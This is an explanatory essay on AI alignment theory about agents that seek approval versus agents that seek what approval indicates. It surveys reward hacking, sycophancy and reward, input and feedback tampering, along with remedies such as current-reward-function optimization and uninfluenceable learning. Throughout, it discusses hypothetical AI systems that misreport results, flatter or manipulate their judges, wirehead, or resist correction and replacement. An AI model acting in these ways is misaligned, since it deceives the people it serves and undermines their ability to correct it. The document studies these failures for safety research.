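# Telling agents that seek approval from agents that seek what approval indicates

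## What is the difference between seeking approval and seeking what approval indicates?

Developers train many AI systems using approval. A person, a program or another AI model marks the system's behavior as good or bad, and training makes approved behavior more frequent. The mark can be a numerical reward, a rating, a passed test or praise. It is supposed to indicate something developers want, such as an accurate answer or a program that runs. That is the intended target, and developers rarely care about the mark itself.

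Such training can produce more than one kind of agent, meaning a system that chooses among actions. An approval-seeker chooses actions to get approval, while a target-seeker chooses actions to achieve the intended target and uses approval as evidence about it. The two may behave identically while approval is accurate. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because it appears when approval is mistaken, absent or open to manipulation.

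### One assistant, four situations

Suppose a language model assistant writes a monthly sales report for a manager, who reads it and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. The manager wants reports that match the ledger but rarely opens it. Sales fell in March, but the manager believes they rose. The assistant can report a fall or a rise, and the manager can approve or disapprove of either report. In the table, 1 means the agent gets what it aims at, and 0 means it does not.

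| Situation | What happens | Approval-seeker | Target-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work approved | The assistant reports the fall; the manager checks the ledger and approves | 1 | 1 |
| Good work disapproved | The assistant reports the fall; the manager does not believe it and disapproves | 0 | 1 |
| Bad work approved | The assistant reports a rise; the manager is pleased and approves | 1 | 0 |
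| Bad work disapproved | The assistant reports a rise; the manager checks the ledger and disapproves | 0 | 0 |

Both agents rank approved good work highest and disapproved bad work lowest, though each has ties. The approval-seeker values an approved falsehood as much as an approved truth, while the target-seeker values a true report the same whether or not the manager likes it. But the approval-seeker prefers approved bad work to disapproved good work, and the target-seeker prefers the reverse.

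The table ranks situations, but an agent often cannot tell which situation it is in. A target-seeker that gets a thumbs down and knows nothing else should suspect that its report was wrong and look again. The rankings lead to different behavior only when the assistant has information of its own. Suppose it has read the ledger, which shows that sales fell, and an email in which the manager looks forward to good March figures. An approval-seeker reports a rise, while a target-seeker reports the fall and expects a thumbs down. Because the target-seeker already knows about the sales, it will treat the thumbs down as evidence of what the manager believes.

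If the manager checked the ledger every month, the mixed rows would never occur and both agents would write the same reports. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes the same point about trained language models. When the grader (whatever issues the approval) and the developer prefer the same behaviour, an observer cannot tell from that behaviour which of them the model is following.

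We can say that an assistant "wants" something without claiming that it has an inner life. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use "X-seeker" for a pattern of computation that favours whichever actions it believes will lead to X. They offer this as a way to predict a system's outputs from its inputs, and don't claim that the system contains anything structured like a belief or a motive.

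### The parts of the feedback process

Things can go wrong at several points between the sales figures and the assistant's training. The world contains everything the agent might affect or learn about, including the ledger. The intended target is one feature of that world, here a report that matches the ledger. The judge is the manager. The channel carries the manager's verdict onward through the button, the network and the database of ratings. The signal is what arrives at the end, a 1 or a 0. In language-model training, this number usually goes to the program that updates the model, and the model may never receive it.

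Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a simpler example. A trainer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. The agent could make fake apricots that fool the observer. It could also seize the button, change how the button affects the reward signal, or take control of the incoming signal directly. The false sales report is like the fake apricots, because it deceives the judge without interfering with how the reward is recorded or delivered. Editing the ratings database would be reward tampering. Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the agent sets its own reward signal to the maximum.

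Arbital also states the problem in symbols. Let $E_1$ equal 1 when an apricot is on the plate, let $E_2, \ldots, E_n$ describe the rest of the environment, and let $R$ be the reward. Early in training, the trainers restrict the agent's actions so that the features $E_{m+1}, \ldots, E_n$ stay at zero, and as long as those features are zero, $R = E_1$. When the restriction is later loosened, some of those features can take other values, and some of those values yield reward without an apricot on the plate, more easily than an apricot does. An agent that learned to make $R$ equal 1 and an agent that learned to make $E_1$ equal 1 have identical records from the early phase, and more data from that phase would not distinguish them.

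A motive can also aim somewhere between what approval indicates and the approval signal itself. In the discussion under Alex Turner's essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one commenter proposes asking where on the causal chain an AI's motivation is aimed. Another guesses that OpenAI's model o3 "wants" to solve the task, in a sense of "task" that is closer to the reward than to human intention and allows tampering with the testing code, but that o3 would not short-circuit the reward itself if it could. Since a passed test is a form of approval, a model like that is still an approval-seeker, even though it aims at passing the test and not at the reward itself.

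### What reward does to a policy

Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that use such signals. It trains a policy, a function that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each available action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, describes training as a cycle of giving the model an example of the task, scoring what it does, and adjusting the parameters in the direction that would have raised the score.

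One of the simplest versions, an algorithm called REINFORCE, makes this adjustment after each action:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The term after $R$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A positive reward makes the policy more likely to repeat the action, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

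In this formula, $R$ multiplies a change to the policy. It is not one of the policy's inputs, and the rule doesn't require the policy to predict or represent it. A policy that does represent its reward may well earn more of it, and training would then strengthen the parts that represent it, but whether that happens depends on which policies arise during training and how they score. Lecture slides by de Font Reaulx, on what reward might correspond to in natural agents, list two demands people make of reward, that it provide update signals and that it be an optimization target, and the formula guarantees only the first.

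Suppose the manager approves the February report. The training update makes whatever computation produced the report more probable. That computation might include looking up figures in the ledger, guessing what the manager hopes to read, and a tendency to end with a table, and one thumbs up can strengthen all three. Later training will separate them only if they lead to different reports and the manager rates those reports differently. Højmark and colleagues cite a case where this never happened. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. So we can know that developers trained this agent with reward without knowing whether it now pursues the reward, the coin or the right-hand wall.

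### Neighbouring ideas

**Reward hacking** is behaviour that scores well without doing the intended task, whatever the motive. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, where optimizing an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. This definition compares two scores and does not refer to motive. In one example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count this as reward-seeking, because the agent had no awareness of any reward process. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also classifies the rote habit of hardcoding answers to faulty tests as reward hacking, separate from the pursuit of reward.

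The phrase "reward hacking" is also ambiguous. The 2026 forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, where training reinforces behavior that developers would rather not have rewarded, from task gaming, where a model cheats at a task given in its prompt. Either can occur without the other, since a faulty reward can teach a model to overuse the word "genuinely", and a model can learn to cheat without a faulty reward, for instance from training on documents about reward hacking. So a hacked test is weak evidence of approval-seeking. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence against it, because an approval-seeker gains nothing from a false report if its manager always checks the ledger.

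**Sycophancy** is harder to keep separate, because the ordinary word implies a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition, a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, to Sharma and colleagues. The benchmarks that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) surveys count behaviours such as repeating a user's errors, changing position under sustained pressure, and excessively validating the user's self-image. But *Institutional AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as "a learned objective proxy (approval-seeking)", which is a claim about the model's objective. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) objects that the term implies an intention to gain human approval, while most studies measure sycophancy without involving humans directly.

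A false March report could come from an approval-seeker, from a habit of agreeing, or from a target-seeker that took the manager's confidence as a sign that the ledger was out of date. The user and the grader may also be different parties. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users and another to please the grader. On short Python tasks where the two wanted different code, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. If an auditor who marks down flattery rated the sales reports, an approval-seeking assistant would contradict the manager.

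**Terminal and instrumental approval-seeking** are both approval-seeking. An agent wants something terminally when it wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally when it wants it as a means to something else. One assistant might treat the thumbs up as an end. Another might collect thumbs up so that nobody retrains it, because it has some further objective to protect. Cotra has an analogy for this, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it on the strength of a work trial. The applicants include saints, who want to help, sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and schemers, who have their own agendas and want the job for the power it brings. In the terms used here these are target-seekers, terminal approval-seekers and instrumental ones. (Cotra's "sycophant" is a type of motive, so the word does not line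 up with the benchmarks above.)

Terminal and instrumental approval-seekers look alike while the grader is watching and has some leverage over them. Højmark and colleagues use a definition that covers both, namely the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their behavior differs once the grader loses its leverage, because the instrumental seeker then has no reason to keep pleasing it. Instrumental approval-seeking can also overlap with target-seeking. An assistant that cares only about accurate reports might still flatter the manager in March to keep a sloppier tool from replacing it in April. That assistant is seeking approval in March even though its final goal is the intended target.

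**Learned habits** may explain a model's behaviour even if it represents neither approval nor what approval indicates. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how training might produce a "kludge", a collection of motivations and routines that together earn high reward, some of them active only in particular contexts. One of these could be as simple as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Cotra reports that people who are optimistic about alignment often expect models to act largely out of habit. One could test whether the assistant ends each sales report with a table out of habit by convincing it that the manager now dislikes tables and finds them unhelpful. An assistant seeking either approval or what approval indicates would then have a reason to drop the table, but one acting only from habit would keep including it.

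### Degree and context

Real models are unlikely to be pure cases. Redwood Research describes its own types of reward-seeker as idealized, with blurry boundaries in practice. A small calculation shows what a mixture would do. Let the assistant value a situation at $wA + (1-w)Q$, where $A$ is 1 if the manager approves, $Q$ is 1 if the report is true, and $w$ is the weight on approval. If a true report has probability $p$ of approval and a false one has probability $q$, the assistant writes the false report only when

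$$w > \frac{1}{1 + q - p}.$$

An assistant lies when the weight it puts on approval exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 0.5 if the false report is sure to please and the true one is sure to offend, but about 0.91 if lying raises the chance of approval by only ten percentage points. An assistant that puts a weight of 0.9 on approval would therefore stay honest under a mildly biased manager, and someone who tested it only under such a manager would mistake it for a target-seeker.

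The weight can also change with the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic researchers that pursues reward hacks when coding but behaves as intended in chat. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation, but reason explicitly about graders on tasks like those in its reinforcement learning. So they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, and limit their claims to the coding environments where they measured it.

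## When does an agent that seeks reward tamper with it, and which designs remove the motive?

An approval-seeking sales assistant that could edit the ratings database could get a thumbs up more easily that way than by writing reports. Whether it would do so depends on how sure it is that the edit will work and on exactly what it maximizes. Theorists have studied these questions in idealized agents that always choose the actions they expect to bring the most reward. Training does not guarantee that motive, so the results describe what a reward maximizer would do if one existed.

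### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined an agent with a delusion box between it and its environment. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. At each step $t$, the agent acts, the environment emits $o^e_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, where $d_t$ is the program the agent has loaded. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged.

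A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from behaving normally. Trying the box is worth at least $p$. Behaving normally is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

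$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is about 67% sure of it, and an agent that expects 0.9 will use it at about 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be, so doing well at the task only delays the switch. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) credits Africa and Ting with a more recent formal account of when controlling the reward channel strictly beats doing the task, and with evidence of grade inflation when a system's own grades set its reward.

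Ring and Orseau also considered an agent with a goal and no reward signal, and concluded that it would use the box too, because they had defined its goal as a pattern of observations and the agent could often produce that pattern sooner with the box than by working. So giving an agent a goal does not make it a target-seeker if the goal concerns what the agent observes. An agent that wants to predict its next observation would use the box to make its observations predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it could not have predicted, would avoid constant use of the box, since it learns nothing about the environment from a signal it wrote itself.

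One might hope that a reward maximizer with a delusion box would at least be harmless, like an addict who never leaves the house. But it needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still see what is going on around it. Ring and Orseau looked at a variation in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case they argued that the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. It already has full reward at every step, and all it can lose is the ability to go on collecting it. (They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and most fall short of full proofs.)

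### How to read a motive off a diagram

The delusion box covers any interference with an agent's inputs, but we need to know where the interference happens to tell which design change removes which motive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to locate it. A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

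An agent has an instrumental goal to influence X if it can influence X and doing so would raise its reward. On the diagram, that requires a chain of arrows from a decision, through X, to a diamond. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves this criterion for problems with a single decision. If no such chain exists, the agent has no reason to control X, however capable it is. If a chain does exist, the agent may have a reason, but the diagram can't establish that it does, because the details of the problem could still remove the reason.

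When every chain from X to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make it more informative, as someone might clean a window to see the street.

This analysis depends on drawing the arrows in the diagram correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) presents pairs of diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, but only one diagram in each pair represents the incentives correctly.

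### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time $t$ as $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that time. These may differ from $\Theta_*$, the settings the designers intended. Users can correct the settings, but the agent can also change them, so its actions can affect later rewards through $\Theta_{t+1}$.

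Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The designers want diamonds, so they intend a setting of $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. When the agent walks past the user, both settings change to the intended values. Stepping on one special tile flips the setting for rocks, and stepping on another flips the setting for diamonds. The agent tampers if it steps on a special tile or takes a detour around the user. A reward maximizer flips the diamond setting to $+1$, leaves the rock setting alone and collects both rocks and diamonds.

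The remedy is to have the agent judge every imagined future by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. At time $k$, the agent maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ over future steps instead of the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Flipping a setting then earns no reward in itself, because the current function scores only the rocks and diamonds that result.

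An agent's motive to protect its settings depends on what it expects to do after they change. Suppose it spends ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then meets the user, who changes its settings, and spends ten more steps pushing the rocks out. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop the user, because by its present settings the last ten steps undo the first ten. An agent without foresight plans as if its present settings will govern everything it does later. That assumption is false, but under it, changing the settings would not affect the reward, so the agent has no motive to protect or change them.

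Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. After finishing, each agent gets the following at every step.

| Agent | What it does | Reward received | Reward by the intended settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Flips the diamond setting, then collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-RF agent with foresight | Avoids the user and the special tiles, then collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
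| Current-RF agent without foresight | Walks past the user, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent with foresight does not wirehead, but by the designers' standard it does worse than the agent that wireheads, because it protects a mistake in its initial settings. The same trait would have been useful if those settings had been right. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an experiment in which the grid started with the correct rule, and the agent could push a word that changed what earned reward. There were more rocks than diamonds, so a standard agent learned to push the word and collect rocks. A current-RF agent earned less reward but collected more diamonds. It learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds and acted on whichever the rule currently favored, so it could have switched to rocks if it had bumped the word by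 accident. An agent without foresight accepts accidental changes to the rule as well as corrections.

Current-RF optimization has other drawbacks. The agent must be able to run the reward function on states that have not happened, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it only receives a number afterwards. The guarantees also depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues admit would be easy to miss. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own settings. Finally, those settings must carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent with foresight might provoke a change just to learn from the user's reaction.

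*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends architectures in which agents neither control their reward signals nor can gain control of them. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward function will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. An agent with no motive to tamper is safer than one that has so far failed to, but designers can both remove the motive and restrict access.

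### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In their second grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of four tiles. Visiting a certain tile adds a fake diamond to that view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A reward maximizer adds four fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

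Current-RF optimization does not help here, because the current reward function also gives a high score to four apparent diamonds. The trick has a drawback for the agent, which needs the same camera to find its way around. If the reward function had a separate camera, that deterrent would disappear.

A reward function that takes in the agent's whole history could in principle solve the problem. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. But anyone who can write such a function already knows what the agent should do and could program the actions directly.

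Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a more practical remedy, which is to calculate utility from what the agent believes about the world. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then considers the possible histories $z$ of the hidden states in that model and weights the utility of each by its probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

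Hibbard illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is happy for them. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

In one of Hibbard's worked examples, an agent directly observes a variable in its environment that can be true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own observation with anything it likes. Because its utility depends on the variable itself, the agent does best by leaving the observation alone. It can then predict three steps in every four and guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrote the observation, it would have to guess every time, and its average would fall to 0.5. If its utility depended on matching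 the observation instead, it could overwrite the observation to fit its guess and get 1 every time.

This agent gains nothing by faking an observation, because the fake does not change the variable in the environment, and it loses information that it needs. Hibbard points out that this loss would disappear in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look. The agent would then be indifferent to the box instead of avoiding it.

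The proposal moves much of the difficulty into the agent's model, because a designer has to describe the target before knowing what the model will look like. In the example of a utility function that is higher when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and something that matches "healthy", and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. Hibbard showed that the approach works in two examples but did not prove it for a general class of agents. In a short follow-up note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepted that the agent needs an accurate model, but argued that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

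Everitt and colleagues found another problem with reward functions that take the agent's beliefs as input. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1, and its model records this as (0.9, 0.1). A retrained model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the old encoding would then reward the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent with foresight may therefore resist improvements to its own understanding. Planning without foresight removes this motive too. Designers must still build a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard if those beliefs are the internal numbers of a neural network.

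### Tampering with the feedback

Designers often train a reward function on human feedback because they cannot write one by hand. An agent that can influence the feedback can influence the function, so Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering. The detour around the user is an example. Armstrong (2015) argued in *Motivated Value Selection* that most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to its values, and that an agent that learns on the job has ample opportunity to interfere.

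An agent without foresight will not resist the user, but it cannot prepare for corrections. For example, it may fill the goal area with rocks the day before someone asks for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that can plan for a correction without trying to steer it. They call this uninfluenceable learning because the agent's actions do not change the expected result of the learning.

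In one version, direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended function $\Theta_*$, which it does not know, using the user's feedback as evidence. Its actions cannot affect $\Theta_*$, so its only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. On the grid, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. In another version, the agent maximizes the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

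These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because an agent that wants informative feedback might interrogate the user by force. The harmless-policy version may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made in the imagined scenario. Direct learning relies on the designer's assumptions about how feedback depends on $\Theta_*$, and the agent cannot check these assumptions against experience because it never observes $\Theta_*$. Value reinforcement learning, which applies the same idea to the reward signal, requires similar assumptions.

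### When the evaluator is a person

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes the shift behind several of these remedies in more general terms. He contrasts agents that predict what an evaluator will output with agents that run the evaluator on imagined outcomes. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the output and plans to make it high, so it gains by seizing the evaluator. An observation-utility agent, an idea from Daniel Dewey, uses the evaluator in its own planning. If it considers a plan to rewire the evaluator, the current evaluator scores that plan and gives it a low score.

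*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a striking difference between reinforcement learners and observation-utility agents. Designers could put a reinforcement learner's evaluator in a box inside the agent, and even have the box punish attempts to modify it, but a learner that understood the setup would still want to take control of the box. An observation-utility agent has no such conflict with its evaluator.

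Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the agent is meant to satisfy a human, because nobody can put the right evaluator inside the agent. Designers then have to define "how much the human likes the plan", and most definitions leave the human open to manipulation.

Suppose the sales assistant's present reward function is "the manager approves of this month's report". When the assistant runs that function on imagined futures, it favors any future in which the manager approves, including those in which it has flattered the manager into approving. Flattery leaves the function unchanged but changes the manager, who is part of the world that the function scores. Demski and Garrabrant give the extreme example of a drug that makes people care only about the drug. An observation-utility agent told to satisfy people could have a reason to hand it out. Basing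 the agent's rewards on its beliefs does not help, because it would correctly believe that the drugged people were satisfied.

We could instead give the assistant a frozen copy of the manager's present judgment, so that it would gain nothing by changing the manager's mind later. But this manager wrongly believes that sales rose in March, and the copy would keep that error. The copy's judgments would also depend on what the assistant chose to show it, which brings back tampering with the inputs. If we let the real manager update the copy, the privacy assumption fails, because the manager's opinions affect the world in ways that do not pass through the assistant, such as by influencing which tools the company buys. The guarantee for agents without foresight then no longer applies.

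A deeper difficulty is that some influence is welcome. An assistant can change the manager's opinion by showing the manager the ledger or by flattery, and a causal influence diagram represents both with the same arrow. Everitt and colleagues address this by using the user's assumptions to define which kinds of influence count as tampering. Those assumptions can be stated in one sentence for a grid environment, but nobody has a complete list for conversation.

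*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models an AI whose actions can change what a person values. It uses a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the person's current values. The same event can score well by the person's old values and badly by the new ones, so a designer has to decide which should count. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

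Demski discusses approval-directed agents as one way to attack the hard problem. Such an agent picks each action according to how much a human would approve of it, and does not plan to maximize approval over time. An assistant built this way has no reason to try in March to make the manager easier to please in April. But it would still write the false March report, since that is the report this manager would approve of. Demski also worries that we might not be able to trust its learned model of human approval, and that it might not compete with agents that plan ahead. Another proposal is decoupled feedback, in which feedback about a situation comes from outside that situation.

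Direct learning handles the drug differently from the other designs because the assistant treats the manager's approval as evidence about the reports, not as a goal. If it knows what the drug does, it will see that a drugged manager's approval carries no information about the reports. But that knowledge has to come from its evidence model, which is its assumptions about what causes the signals it receives. Everitt and colleagues note that one standard evidence model, which treats the user as a roughly rational person pursuing the intended task, does not cover feedback that the agent has corrupted. An assistant with that model could mistake the drugged manager's approval for a sincere opinion.

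## How can reward be treated as evidence about a goal?

The forum commenter paul_dfr distinguishes two readings of the reward signal. On the constitutive reading, which is the textbook one, the agent optimizes the signal itself. On the evidential reading, which an agent needs in order to use approval as evidence, the signal carries information about a hidden quantity, and the agent optimizes that quantity.

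### The evidentialist decision process

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives a formal version of the evidential reading in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on what reward corresponds to in people and other animals. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are innate and simple, and that the mind uses them to estimate something else, called basic value. Similarly, the visual system uses signals from the retina to update an estimate of how far away an object is, and that estimate is about the object, not the retina. The talk contrasts this proposal with two other answers. One is that reward is itself an innate signal that food, sex and injury set off. Love and science would then be only means to more of the signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. The other is that reward is the achievement of goals a person has acquired, such as their children's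 well-being. But people seem to acquire goals by learning, and learning already needs something to optimize.

The mathematics starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step. The evidentialist version adds a hidden parameter $\theta$, which fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The agent never observes the true parameter, $\theta^*$. It receives a signal $o_{t+1}$, and an observation model $P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)$ gives the probability of each signal under each hypothesis about $\theta$. The agent's belief $b_t(\theta)$ then changes by Bayes' rule:

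$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\, b_t(\theta).$$

After receiving a signal, the agent raises the probability of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It estimates how good a state is by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. If the observation model is correct and the signals are not systematically misleading, the agent's belief concentrates on $\theta^*$. The standard process is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value.

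An agent can manage without Bayes' rule under one further condition. Temporal-difference learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the long-run reward from each state and corrects it after every step:

$$\delta = o + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta.$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ is a step size. If a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, $\delta$ is positive and the sound comes to predict something good. De Font-Reaulx's condition is that the signal equals basic value on average at each step:

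$$E[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

When this holds and the agent stores a separate estimate for each state, the estimates converge on true long-run basic value. Random noise averages out, but a consistent bias remains. De Font-Reaulx illustrates this failure with an agent whose true target is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Suppose a donut is worth −1 and an apple +1, but the signal averages +1 for the donut and +0.3 for the apple. The learner will come to prefer donuts, however many meals it eats.

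The convergence result helps only modestly in telling approval-seekers from target-seekers. A temporal-difference learner performs the same arithmetic whether reward is read as its goal or as evidence about its goal, so it follows the signal when the signal and basic value diverge. De Font-Reaulx also describes a person who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. The person inferred that the donut was less valuable without learning this from a reward signal. Such an inference requires beliefs about value that other facts can change.

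De Font-Reaulx argues that basic value needs only a role in the agent's mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and need not be an objective good that exists in the world. For example, we could explain the behavior of someone who optimizes for holiness even if nothing were holy. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build target-seekers, because an agent could treat approval as evidence about holiness, or about the manager's mood, and never pursue the developers' intended target.

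### Explaining away

The observation model matters most when a signal has more than one possible cause. Suppose the assistant's work is good with probability 0.5. The judge approves good work with probability 0.9 and bad work with probability 0.2. After an approval, the probability that the work is good becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82.$$

Now suppose the assistant has flattered the judge, who then approves with probability 0.95 whatever the quality of the work. The same calculation gives

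$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

The assistant has learned nothing from the approval, because the flattered judge was as likely to approve bad work as good work. Disapproval from this judge would be equally uninformative, although without flattery it would have lowered the probability that the work was good to about 0.11.

An assistant may also be unsure whether flattery took place, perhaps because a colleague handled the meeting. If it puts the chance of flattery at 0.2, an approval raises the probability of good work to about 0.72. It also raises the probability of flattery to about 0.30, since flattery would help explain the approval. If the assistant then learns that the colleague did flatter the judge, the probability of good work falls back to 0.5. This pattern is called explaining away. Lorell, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates it with a sidewalk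 that either rain or a sprinkler could have made wet. Learning that the sprinkler ran makes rain less likely.

A temporal-difference learner facing the same judge would value honest good work at 0.9, honest bad work at 0.2 and flattery at 0.95, so it would learn to flatter. An agent that used Bayes' rule but left flattery out of its evidence model would still assign a probability of 0.82 to the work being good after every approval.

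### Do people treat reward this way?

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) that people already treat reward as evidence about their own values. People often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it and found it disappointing. These remarks express beliefs about their own values. Such beliefs must respond to some kind of evidence, and Wentworth and Lorell guess that this evidence is the brain's reward signals.

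Their main example is a first taste of escamoles. The food is delicious, so the eater assigns it a high value. Then someone explains that escamoles are ant larvae, and the eater's disgust lowers the estimate. Someone else says that they are very healthy, which raises the estimate without any reward signal because the eater already believes that health is valuable. Finally, the eater realizes that a built-in aversion to putting insects in one's mouth would produce disgust whether or not escamoles conflicted with the eater's values. Like the sprinkler, the aversion is an alternative explanation, so the disgust is weaker evidence than it seemed, and the eater partly reverses the downgrade.

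It is less clear what such beliefs are about. In a follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later. They argue that a person's values are likewise real to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly summarizes many reward signals. They grant that this is an empirical claim and that human rewards might not have such a summary. A person's values have changed if earlier signals fit one valuation and later signals fit another, but if a single valuation fits them all, only the person's beliefs have changed. A drug rush is like half the television screen turning blue, a familiar malfunction that the viewer doesn't mistake for a change in the object.

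Rats dislike a strong taste of salt until they are short of salt, and then they like it. One commenter on the essay preferred to say that the rats value a stable internal balance throughout, and worried that the theory equates value with reward. The reply was that the theory allows this description if one valuation summarizes the signals better than two.

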